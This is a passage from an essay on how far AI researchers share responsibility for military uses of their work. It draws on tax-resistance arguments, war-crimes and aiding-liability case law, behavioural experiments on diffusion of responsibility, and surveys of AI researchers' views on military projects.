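Researchers also have more influence than taxpayers. In February 2026, two coalitions that included workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands for unrestricted use of AI (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, 2026). In March, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). The former employee who wrote *Why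 I left Google DeepMind* had persuaded Dean to sign and had also written a 25-page proposal that included contract language. Google made its own deal with the military anyway. The episode is discouraging, but few taxpayers ever get the chance to propose terms for a military software contract.

The strongest point in A's favour is that A's work, like most tax, is not earmarked for war. Pogge imagines a taxpayer who withholds 4% of their tax because 4% of federal spending goes to the war in Iraq. The government spreads the loss over everything it does, so the taxpayer's contribution to the war falls by only 4%. Similarly, if A refused every military project and worked only on long documents, the army would still get the resulting improvement.

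This is also a problem for schemes that would excuse objectors from paying for war. *Why Liberal States Must Accommodate Tax Resistors* argues that liberal states should accommodate conscientious tax resisters for the same reasons they should accommodate people who refuse to fight. That seems right as far as the objector's conscience is concerned. But if Congress let objectors send their taxes to hospitals instead, it could replace the money with other people's taxes, and the army would lose nothing. A lab that let its staff decline military projects would help B, who has a project to decline, but would do little for A.

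The telephone tax is a better comparison for B, because resisters saw it as a tax for the war. Some lab work has an equally specific purpose. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security customers. Engineers who build such models know from the start who the work is for.

### What the sums show

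The average US taxpayer paid $20,260 in 2025, according to *Tax Day 2026* (2026) by the National Priorities Project, a research group critical of military spending. About a fifth of that, $4,049, went to weapons and war, excluding care for veterans and interest on the national debt. Pentagon contractors received $1,870 of the $4,049. The group estimated the average taxpayer's share of the Iran war at $130 if the war cost $35 billion. At Healy's figure of $40 billion, the share would be about $150. By Pogge's reasoning, a taxpayer who withheld $150 would reduce their contribution to the war by a little over $1.

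Labs don't publish a military share for each researcher, so any estimate requires assumptions. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose that A's lab collects the full amount over two years and has 4,000 employees (an invented figure, like the salary and total revenue below). The contract would bring in $25,000 a year per employee, about six times what the average taxpayer pays for weapons and war.

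Other ways of counting give very different answers. If the lab's total revenue is $20 billion a year, the army provides only 0.5% of it, whereas a fifth of the average tax bill goes to the military. If A is single and earns $500,000, A owes roughly $140,000 in federal income tax, and about $28,000 of that goes to the military. This is more than A's share of the contract. If money were the right measure, paying taxes would be a more serious moral problem for A than working at the lab.

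That is hard to believe. The calculation wrongly treats what the army paid the lab as a measure of how much the lab helped it. A lab that published its model's weights would earn nothing from the army but might help it more, and a lab that halved its price would not halve its responsibility. Dividing the revenue equally also assigns the canteen cook the same $25,000 as the senior researcher. Money is also very easy to replace. If the dentist paid no tax, the government would borrow slightly more, while the lab would need months to replace A.

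Shares of the harm are a better comparison. In the earlier example, with invented numbers, A's share of eighty deaths was 0.4 of a death. The average taxpayer's $4,049 is about four billionths of this year's $1 trillion military budget. Four billionths of eighty deaths is about 0.0000003 of a death, less than a millionth of A's share.

Each of Glover's bean-stealing bandits bears some responsibility for the harm, however small, but some consequences for the contributor require a much larger share. Philosophers of war ask whether civilians who support an unjust war become legitimate targets. Justice Everywhere's *Causal Contribution in War* reports that Cécile Fabre, Seth Lazar and Jeff McMahan have suggested that civilians' contributions are usually too small or remote for that. Blame is far less drastic than killing, so a contribution much too small to make someone a target could still justify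 some blame.

It takes even less to justify a duty to share the cost of repair. If the US government paid $1 million for each of the forty people killed, the average taxpayer would pay about 15 cents, by the National Priorities Project's method. If the lab's employees had to pay instead, each would pay $10,000. The state should pay first because it committed the wrong and can spread the cost widely, and the dentist has little reason to resent the 15 cents. The lab should also contribute if it was reckless in making the sale.

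### Which of the four can use the comparison

D has the strongest claim to be treated like a taxpayer. D published work that anyone can use, with no military customer in mind, and knew less about where it would go than a taxpayer who can look up the military budget. Nobody compelled D to publish, but D does not need compulsion as an excuse. Anyone who does not hold the dentist responsible should reach the same conclusion about D.

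B can't claim to be like a taxpayer, because B volunteered, earned a salary for this particular work and knew what it was for. Even someone who paid the telephone tax throughout the Vietnam War had the excuse that the law required it.

Only part of the comparison with taxpayers applies to A. A's work was general, like the dentist's money, but A was free to stop and had more influence. An investor who buys government bonds is a closer comparison. Investors choose to lend to the state, earn interest, and know that some of the money will go to the army, though none of it is earmarked. People seldom blame bondholders for a war, so compulsion can't be the only thing that excuses taxpayers. But in the 1970s and 1980s campaigners did blame the banks that lent to apartheid South Africa, because by then it was widely known what that state was doing. General support for an institution, whether through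 a loan or through work like A's, is easy to excuse while the institution's conduct is mostly decent, and much harder to excuse once its wrongs are well known.

C differs from A only in motive. C resembles someone who buys newly issued shares from a company to challenge its directors at the annual meeting. That can be a good reason to buy, but the company has the investor's money whether or not the directors listen.

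## What the law requires of those who supply the means

Since 1946, courts have judged people who supplied poison gas, radios and software that others used to commit crimes. The defendants faced death sentences or large claims for damages, so their lawyers argued the usual defences thoroughly. Courts ask how much the supplier's help contributed to the crime, and what the supplier knew or wanted. They mostly agree about contribution, but they have disagreed for decades about whether a supplier must want the crime to happen to be liable, or need only know about it.

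### The sale of Zyklon B

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that was the sole agent for Zyklon B, a prussic-acid gas, east of the Elbe. Barracks and camps used the gas to kill lice, and the SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. According to the official trial report, *The Zyklon B Case*, Tesch's counsel argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime, even if Tesch had known something of the other use. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that they had to be sure of three facts: that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it would be used to kill people. The prosecution therefore did not have to prove that Tesch wanted the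 killing.

Most of the trial concerned what the men knew. A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had read a travel report in which Tesch recorded an army plan to kill Jews with prussic acid and offered to train SS men to do it. Tesch denied this. The prosecution had no direct evidence against Weinbacher. It argued that a competent manager who ran the firm for up to 200 days a year, and earned a commission on its profits, must have known why Auschwitz ordered so much gas. His counsel answered that it takes far less gas to kill people than to kill insects, so the orders would not have looked odd. The court convicted both men. Tesch's counsel asked for a lighter sentence, arguing that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means, but the British hanged them both.

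Drosihn's case is closer to that of an ordinary lab employee. He travelled to camps to check the delousing chambers and had no part in sales. The judge advocate said that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, no amount of knowledge could make him guilty. The court acquitted him, but the report gives no reasons, so the court's members may have believed that he didn't know. The bookkeeper and two stenographers said they had known of the plan or the killing in 1942, but they appeared only as witnesses. Weinbacher's counsel complained that nobody had charged them.

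A US tribunal at Nuremberg later acquitted executives of the chemical company IG Farben of war crimes involving the same gas. *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit that reviews the postwar trials at length, attributes the acquittal to a lack of evidence that the executives knew of the SS's criminal purposes. The two trials differed in the evidence of what the suppliers knew.

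Another tribunal convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick of giving money to the SS, and thought it "immaterial" whether the SS spent the money on salaries or on lethal gas. The tribunal considered the SS criminal as a whole, so its reasoning would not cover general support for an army that mostly obeys the law, such as tax or A's work on long documents, which is not earmarked for anything wrong.

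### Helping an army that commits crimes

Under the case law of the modern international tribunals, an accomplice must give assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime. The help can take almost any form. Charles Taylor, then president of Liberia, sent rebels in Sierra Leone weapons and fighters, but also satellite phones, a long-range radio and people to operate it. In September 2013 the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld his conviction. They reasoned that the communications equipment had helped the rebel leaders plan operations in which their men committed crimes. The judges held that an act should be judged by its "effect in fact", so even innocuous equipment such as satellite phones can qualify as assistance. They also counted a guesthouse that Taylor had provided for both peace talks and the transfer of arms.

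In two other cases the help was information, so they are the closest precedents for a targeting platform. Waldemar Klingelhoefer, who served with a German killing unit, drew up and handed over lists of Communist officials, and a Nuremberg tribunal held him responsible as an accessory to their murders. Emmanuel Rukundo, a chaplain in the Rwandan army, pointed out Tutsi refugees to soldiers, who took them away and killed them. The Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges held that pointing them out was substantial assistance.

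The hard cases concern people who help an army fight a war in which it also commits crimes. Momčilo Perišić, chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, supplied the Bosnian Serb army while it was committing atrocities. In February 2013 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted him, ruling that an accomplice's assistance had to be "specifically" directed towards the crimes, not merely connected with them "in some way". Someone who backs a war effort in general would usually be acquitted under this test.

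The specific direction requirement lasted less than a year. In January 2014, in the case of Nikola Šainović and others over the expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber held that the law did not require specific direction. It left an army general, Vladimir Lazarević, convicted of aiding the expulsions. The judges in Taylor's case had already rejected the requirement, and the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected it again in 2015.

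Without a requirement of specific direction, courts must rely mainly on proof of knowledge to separate accomplices from ordinary suppliers, so it matters a great deal how certain that knowledge must be. In its *Furundžija* judgment of 1998, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that an accomplice need not know precisely which crime will follow, so long as he is aware that one of a number of crimes will probably be committed and one of them is. Read literally, that rule would cover many suppliers, even the people who make an army's boots, if they know that the army will probably commit some crime. A's invented estimate of a 0.69 chance that the model would play a part in at least one clearly unlawful strike would count as "probably". But Furundžija was a commander who interrogated a woman himself while his colleague raped her, and the tribunal was not considering suppliers who know only that a large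 army will commit some crime somewhere over five years.

### Purpose and knowledge in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, appears to require more than knowledge. Article 25(3)(c) covers people who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. David Scheffer, who led the US negotiators, has explained the wording as a compromise between the older knowledge standard and the specific intent that some countries wanted to require.

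Lawyers still disagree about what the compromise means. Two US appeals courts have read it to require that the helper act in order to advance the crime. Tesch might have been acquitted under that standard, since he could say that he wanted to be paid and didn't care what became of the prisoners. He would be guilty under the reading of Scheffer and some scholars, who interpret "purpose" in line with the treaty's general definition of intent. That definition includes being aware that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

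Article 25(3)(d) also covers anyone who intentionally contributes in some other way to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, if they either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. The court used this provision in 2014 to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, partly for his role in getting weapons to the men who attacked a village. It would not apply to a supplier to an army in which one officer breaks the rules, because one officer is not a group with a criminal plan. An engineer who knew that a whole targeting unit had agreed to ignore civilian deaths would be at greater risk of liability.

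The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so it could try a lab's managers but not the lab itself. The United States has not joined the treaty that created the court, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes that anyone commits on a member state's territory.

### Twitter and Cisco in the American courts

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned services that anyone could use. A member of ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub, and his family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets Americans claim damages from those who aid terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies knew that ISIS used their platforms and, the family alleged, did little to stop it.

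The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) gives the test for liability as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The family had to connect the companies with this attack, not just with ISIS in general. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's reason, which was that under a looser test "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods and services". Justice Thomas observed that wrongdoers also use mobile phones and email.

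A lab with a defence contract is less protected from liability than Twitter was. Twitter let ISIS members sign up on the same terms as everyone else, whereas the lab negotiated with its customer and may have built a special version for it. Thomas wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News, that judges may "more easily infer" culpable assistance when the defendant's acts are directly linked to the wrong. The Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that banks may still be liable because they know more about their customers than social networks do.

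American law can also be much stricter when legislators want it to be. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" for terrorist groups that covers help with their peaceful activities, because such help frees resources for violence and lends the groups legitimacy. A company that sold software to ISIS could not defend itself by showing that the software also ran hospitals. The ordinary rule for suppliers is lenient partly because the law allows them to help most of their customers.

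Cisco, the American network equipment company, faced much more specific allegations than Twitter. In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999, sued the company over the "Golden Shield", a national surveillance system. They alleged that Cisco's engineers in California designed the system to identify Falun Gong believers online, and that security officers used its data to find, detain and torture them. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, an Associated Press report (Sherman, 2026), describes a 2008 company presentation that advertised products able to identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web.

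A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2023. The appeals judges held that liability under international law requires substantial assistance and knowledge, and that the allegations, if true, met both tests. Their answers to Cisco's defences also apply to AI companies. Cisco argued that police could use the tools lawfully, but the judges replied that Zyklon B had lawful uses too. Cisco also argued that US export rules did not restrict sales of network equipment to Chinese police. The judges thought that a government's decision not to regulate a product did not give anyone permission to help torturers with it. They gave weight to the allegation that China could not then have built such a system itself. A customer's lack of alternatives thus strengthens the case against a supplier, although Tesch's judges gave him no credit for the fact that the SS had alternatives.

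On 23 June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit's ruling by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in US courts. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that only Congress can create new rights to sue under the statute, so nobody can use it to sue someone for aiding a violation. Eight justices also agreed that a separate law on torture does not cover people who only assist a torturer. The case went back to the lower courts, which must dismiss the claims.

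No court tried the facts, and the majority did not find that Cisco had behaved properly. Before the justices, Cisco argued about who may sue and where, and did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding torture. Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, complains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the ruling ended any effective examination of the claims under federal law. Foreign victims of the imaginary strike would meet the same obstacle if they sued an American lab.

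### Programmers of autonomous weapons

No judgment reviewed here concerns a person who trained or adapted an AI model. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, the legal scholar Marta Bo examines whether programmers could be guilty of war crimes as perpetrators, even if no one else committed a crime they could have assisted. This could matter when a weapon chooses its own target and its user did not intend the unlawful result.

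Bo argues that programmers can be responsible only for harm they had control over. They must have been able to understand and foresee the risk that caused the harm, and dealing with that risk must have been part of their job. A programmer may be responsible if a drone attacks civilians because of a badly designed algorithm, but probably not if the cause was training data that somebody else mislabelled or an unpredictable change in enemy tactics. Jamming and hacking fall in between, since a programmer may have had a duty to protect the weapon against foreseeable attacks. Programmers come closest to liability when they adjust a weapon's targeting settings before or during an operation, because they can then foresee the risks of a particular attack.

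Even then, prosecutors would have to prove a guilty state of mind. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* notes that an unlawful attack requires some form of intent or knowledge, which leaves gaps in responsibility when a machine's mistake kills civilians. According to the Asser Institute's *In or out of control?*, Bo also thinks other routes, including product liability and state responsibility, are often more relevant.

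Practice so far points the same way. After one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators blamed both the company and the safety driver. Prosecutors charged the driver but dropped the criminal investigation of Uber. Bo sees this as typical of a tendency to look first to the user of an autonomous system. The strike on the courier would be simpler than any of these cases, because the platform worked and a human gave the order. Any charge against B would be for assisting the officer, a form of liability that Bo's chapter does not cover.

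### How the four would fare

D would not face a charge under any of these rules, because D knew nothing of the army, the platform or the crime, and had no dealings with the people who committed it. A knew that the lab sold to the armed forces, but not that this officer or his unit meant to commit a crime. The judge advocate's remark about Drosihn would also help A, who had no more control over the lab's sales than Drosihn had over the gas. C is in the same position as A under a knowledge test, and in a safer one under a purpose test, because C took the job to prevent such deaths.

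Of the four, only B could be affected by the choice of test, and the result depends on facts that the original story leaves open. The platform's help in finding the courier was plainly substantial. The table shows how B would probably fare with different degrees of knowledge, assuming that B keeps doing the job for the salary and doesn't want any civilian to die.

| What B knows | Knowledge test (Taylor, Šainović) | Specific direction (Perišić) | Purpose, strictly read (Rome Statute) |
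|---|---|---|---|
| Officers use the platform to choose lawful targets | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| This unit has several times accepted excessive civilian deaths | Arguable | Not liable | Not liable |
| The officer is about to strike the building, with forty civilians inside, and needs B to keep the platform running | Liable | Probably liable | Doubtful |

The middle row is the realistic case, because an engineer who works beside a targeting unit is likely to learn the unit's habits well before learning of any particular crime. Under the knowledge test, each report of an earlier unlawful strike makes it harder for B to claim ignorance of the next.

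The lab's managers, though, face the greatest legal risk. Tesch and Weinbacher ran the business that made the sales, and the court sentenced them to hang and acquitted the technician. A chief executive who renewed the army's contract after credible reports of such strikes would be in a worse legal position than any of the engineers, at least in a court that applied the knowledge test and had jurisdiction. A clause limiting the model to lawful uses would help the executive only while there was reason to think the army was complying with it.

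### Why the bar is high

These demanding rules exist partly for fairness to the accused. A criminal conviction can lead to prison, and Tesch and Weinbacher were executed after theirs, so courts should convict only on strong proof. What someone knew is hard to prove years later. Suppliers also need to know in advance which sales are criminal, and if merchants were liable for what every customer did, they would refuse many harmless people.

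Other reasons have little to do with the accused. States arm their allies, so their negotiators had an interest in a treaty that did not make the officials involved criminals. In Cisco's case, the majority worried that judges would interfere in foreign policy and take over the work of Congress. Those may be good reasons for a court to stay out, but they don't make it more acceptable to build a system for hunting religious believers.

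An acquittal therefore means different things in different cases. Perišić was acquitted because of a legal rule that the same tribunal abandoned within a year. The IG Farben executives were acquitted because the prosecution failed to prove what they knew, but they may still have suspected a great deal and asked no questions. Friends, colleagues and employers can reasonably respond to that possibility, since refusing to work with someone requires less proof than convicting him.

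The law of war crimes also does not cover people who assist lawful strikes in an unjust war. Criminal courts mostly have to choose between guilty and not guilty, although the sentence can reflect degrees of fault. The small share of blame that might fall on A is too little to interest a prosecutor, but it could still be a good reason for A to object to a contract.

Defenders of military work can fairly reply that the law deserves some deference, because legislatures and judges have thought hard about where to draw these lines. A researcher who keeps to them is not simply following a private opinion about which wars are just. That is a reasonable answer to a critic who merely dislikes the army, but it is weaker where lawmakers have not considered the question, as with Cisco's exports, or where the government that buys the model also decides, at least at first, which of its own uses are lawful.

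## Experiments and surveys on indirect responsibility

Bruno Tesch's lawyer argued that the SS would have managed without Tesch, a version of the familiar excuse that someone else will do it if I don't. Economists have since measured how much this excuse changes what people do, mostly by offering students money to allow something that most of them consider wrong. Psychologists and economists have also studied whether people blame someone less when the harm passes through a third party, and surveys have asked AI researchers what military work they would accept. This evidence describes how people behave and judge, so it can't show that an excuse is sound, though it may show where people accept one too easily.

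### Ten euros or a mouse

"Morals and Markets" (Armin Falk and Nora Szech, 2013) reports that people were substantially more willing to kill a mouse in a market than when they decided alone (abstract quoted in Improbable Research, *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market*, 2013). Of the 124 participants who decided alone, 46.0% took €10 and let the experimenters gas a healthy young mouse rather than give up the money to save it. Other participants bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In those pairs, 72.2% of the 36 sellers accepted €10 or less.

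Economists soon disputed this. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results supported the opposite conclusion about markets. A more specific problem was that sellers bargained for ten rounds, while people deciding alone chose only once.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) tested the effects of markets and repetition separately. Participants in Zurich could receive up to 20 Swiss francs for giving up a 60-franc donation that would fund a leprosy patient's operation. In a single round, 41.2% of those outside a market accepted 10 francs or less to give up the donation, compared with 41.8% of those in one. Over ten rounds, the figures were 69.4% and 74.5%. Repetition therefore had a much larger effect than the market, which made little difference.

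Some of that rise comes from classifying people by the lowest price they accepted in any round. If we use each person's median price, the figure is about 57% with or without a market. Outside the market, nearly 60% of participants changed their price at least once in ten rounds. In their most scrupulous round, these people behaved much like those who decided only once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a good decision in one round may have made people feel entitled to make a worse one later.

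AI researchers also decide repeatedly, because they can resign in any month. Nobody has shown that the Zurich result carries over to careers, but if it does, a researcher who turned down a military project last year may find it easier to accept the next one.

### When one person is enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people are more willing to cause harm when others may cause it anyway. They put 128 students in groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each student could take €10 or refuse it, without knowing what the others chose, and if anyone accepted, all eight mice died. A refusal was "pivotal", meaning that it saved the mice, only if the other seven students also refused. In these groups 58.6% took the money, and every group lost all its mice. Of 124 students who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took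 the money. The figures for the students who decided alone match those from 2013, so this is probably the same comparison group.

Falk and colleagues explain why someone who cares only about results would behave like this. Let the value of the €10 be 1, let c be how bad the eight deaths are for this person on the same scale, and let p be the chance of being pivotal. Taking the money is worth 1 − c. Refusing is worth −(1 − p) × c, because the mice die anyway unless the refusal is pivotal. Taking the money is at least as good as refusing when:

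c ≤ 1 ÷ p

Someone who is certain that their choice will decide whether the deaths occur should take the money only if preventing the deaths is worth no more than €10 to them. If the chance is one in ten, they should take it even if preventing the deaths is worth €100 to them.

We can apply the same rule to the invented figures for A and the senior researcher if we treat their replaceability factors of 0.21 and 0.75 as values of p. Suppose both think the harm they would contribute to is twice as bad as the job is good for them. A accepts the job because 2 is less than 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8. The senior researcher declines because 2 is more than 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3.

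The students' choices fitted the rule fairly well, since those who thought their own choice was unlikely to decide the outcome took the money much more often. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% would have refused the money whatever they expected the others to do.

They also estimate that the average student thought the eight deaths as bad as losing about €71. Most groups still caused the deaths, though each member could gain only €10. A binding agreement to refuse would have left the average member better off, but the students had no way to make one. Without an agreement, one student's refusal had little chance of preventing the deaths. Even if the other seven had been as scrupulous as the people who decided alone, the chance of all seven refusing would have been only about 1.3% (0.54⁷).

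In 2017 the team repeated the experiment with 481 students, who could keep €10 or have the experimenters give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. When the students unexpectedly had to choose again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among those who decided alone.

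In another set of groups, students chose one after another, and each knew what the earlier ones had done. About 95% kept the money if somebody before them had already cancelled the donation, compared with about 32% if nobody had. The donation survived in two of the 30 groups.

This design resembles a defence ministry that needs only one supplier. If seven labs offer similar models, six refusals achieve little when the seventh lab signs, and a lab that signs after its rivals is in the position of the students late in the line. Those students had nothing left to save, but a lab that signs late can still make a difference by lowering the ministry's costs or weakening the terms its rivals negotiated. The design fits engineers less well, because a targeting project needs many of them. The experiment therefore tested the excuse that refusing changes nothing in the setting where it is most plausible.

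### Whether a shared norm helps

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman compared three kinds of market in which each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one, any trader could supply all the demand alone, so nobody could reduce the total number of trades by holding back. In that market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. The figures were 16% and 32% in the two markets where an individual could reduce the total.

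Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the least scrupulous traders taking over the market could explain the results. They ran groups made up only of people with middling moral preferences, and the results were just as bad. When they gave some traders information suggesting that many others were active, those traders became more active themselves. Traders rated the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets but made them anyway.

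Bartling and Özdemir are more hopeful in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), where they conclude that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits the excuse's effect. In an earlier version (2017), they concluded more firmly that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the act, but did where no norm existed. Ziegler's traders are a counterexample to the 2017 conclusion, since they recognised a norm and broke it. A norm probably helps most when a person can still make some difference by following it.

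### Harm through somebody else

The experiments above are about people who could do the harm themselves, whereas A and B mostly contribute to harm that other people do. Falk and colleagues list delegation among the arrangements that make unfair outcomes more likely.

In an experiment Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher published in 2012, one player could divide some money fairly or unfairly, or let another player choose. Those who lost out could then pay to punish the others. They mostly punished whoever made the final choice, so a player who wanted the unfair division could escape much of the blame by delegating the choice. In a 2011 study by Lucas Coffman, outside observers punished a player who kept money from a poorer one, but they punished less when an intermediary stood between the two, even if the intermediary was passive and the poorer player ended up with less.

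In a 2009 study, Neeru Paharia and colleagues asked people to judge a drug company that made a cancer drug more expensive. In one version the company raised the price itself, and in the other it sold the rights to a smaller firm, which then raised the price. People who read only one version judged the company more leniently if it had acted through another firm, but people who compared the two versions did not. When they had time to reflect, indirectness mattered to them only to the extent that it suggested the company had less knowledge or control.

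That considered judgement agrees with the argument that extra steps between a contributor and a harm do not in themselves excuse anyone. It also suggests that managers at a lab that sells to an army through a contractor should imagine selling the same model directly to the same officers, with the same knowledge of what those officers do. If the direct sale seems worse, they should be able to name a difference the contractor makes, such as a review that the army would otherwise skip.

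### Distrusting one's own excuses

An argument that excuses people can be correct even if they accept it because it is convenient. In the groups of eight, no refusal saved a mouse, so the students who expected theirs to achieve nothing were right. People who feel guilty about everything also have psychological motives.

The students also showed little sign of deceiving themselves about their power. In the charity experiment, they greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal, which was close to zero. However, 87 people with no stake in the outcome gave similar estimates of that chance. If self-interest had distorted the students' beliefs, they should have rated their influence lower than the outsiders did, but on average they rated it slightly higher.

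Ziegler's traders provide the better reason for distrust, because they did what they called inappropriate once nobody could hold the total down. They were right about the market, but they stopped acting on their own standards. The greater danger for an engineer like B is using a correct estimate of how fast the contractor would fill the post as a reason to stop thinking about the work, rather than getting the estimate wrong. Even if B is entirely replaceable, B can still owe the managers a report about officers who accept high civilian tolls.

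A researcher who suspects a biased estimate can ask a colleague who has nothing to gain, as in the charity experiment. Recruiters at other companies know how long such jobs stay unfilled. Writing the estimate down before a salary offer arrives also helps, because the researcher can then see whether it changes afterwards.

All of these findings come from short sessions with small stakes, and most participants were university students. Saving a mouse in the Bonn experiment did not put anyone's visa or career at risk, as refusing military work can, so AI researchers face a much stronger temptation to take part. However, the students were anonymous, whereas an engineer who refuses has colleagues who notice and may follow.

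### What AI researchers said in 2019

Surveys can show whether AI researchers share a norm about military work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Because the survey took place three years before ChatGPT, the answers are not a guide to opinion in 2026.

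Each respondent considered two of three kinds of military work and rated their support for other researchers in their country doing each kind, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Those who opposed a kind of work then chose what they would do if their own organisation took it on.

| Kind of work | Average rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
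| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% |

So in 2019 there was something like a professional norm against autonomous weapons, but none against logistics, and opinion on surveillance was divided. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the replacement excuse should influence people most in the unsettled areas. A platform that suggests buildings to an officer who gives the order fits none of the three categories neatly, and a general-purpose model can serve all of them. We can therefore infer little from the respondents' views on weapons about how they would have judged A.

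Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. The question was hypothetical, so respondents risked nothing by answering this way. However, about 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition the year before against Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision project, which is some evidence of real commitment. In the survey, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract and 9% opposed it.

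Zhang and colleagues also found that AI researchers trust the US military much less than the American public does. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents working in the United States gave the military an average of 0.73 for trust to develop AI in the public interest, while the public gave it 1.56 in a 2018 survey. Defenders of military work can fairly ask why researchers should act on a distrust that most of the public does not share. Researchers could answer that they know the technology better, though this gives them no special knowledge of the military.

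In the same survey, 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. D published a method, as most respondents would expect. A majority (59%) also wanted institutions to discuss the ethics of a paper before publication. Such a discussion might have led D to consider military uses, though a method for saving memory would probably have been approved.

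Another survey of the period, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group in Washington, asked only AI professionals in the United States about working with the Department of Defense. Zhang and colleagues report that these professionals were also more opposed to battlefield uses than to other military work. The CSET report's title, which begins with "Cool projects" and goes on to a "murderous American war machine", suggests how far opinions differed.

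### What firms, engineers and students say

Managers, not researchers, decide whether a company sells to an army. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a law thesis, is mainly about why AI firms do or don't work with the US Department of Defense. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them. He concluded that the industry sees the department as an attractive customer, and that contract law and procurement rules are among the biggest obstacles to working with it.

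Bowne was serving in the US armed forces and wanted to help the department buy more AI, and firms that would never sell to it had less reason to take part in his research. Still, his finding is a reason not to treat the 2019 survey as the view of the industry, because researchers who distrust the military may work for managers who mainly dislike its paperwork.

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a study published in 2023. The engineers often thought the questions in ethical guidelines were outside their responsibility or beyond their power to answer. Modern software combines many modules from different makers, and the interviewees tended to assume that ethical checks were a job for the next or previous person in the production chain.

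In the strike case, A could leave the question of civilian deaths to B, and B could leave it to the officer. The officer might assume that the lab and the contractor had tested the platform for this risk. Each would be partly right, since nobody can check everything, but each would be relying on a check that none of them had confirmed. The remedy is for each to ask the next person what they check, and to tell the previous person what they don't check themselves.

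In *Abstracted Away*, three graduate students, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), describe what happens to people who do raise such questions. They recorded 16 hours of conversation about their own experiences and looked for common themes. All three were working on AI capabilities and hoped the technology would improve lives. Soon after starting their degrees, they learned from the news and from a study of computer-vision research that military and surveillance users were adopting work like theirs.

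Their fellow students were curious but kept an emotional distance. More senior researchers kindly advised them to build "ethical" versions of the technology, which seemed to them to assume that somebody would build it anyway. Some also warned them against becoming merely the "ethics person" in their field. Raman and colleagues use the term "affect abstraction" for the way researchers detach emotionally from their work so they can tolerate the harm it does. They recommend treating discomfort as a possible sign of real harm, preferably in a group, so that the most junior person doesn't carry the risk alone.

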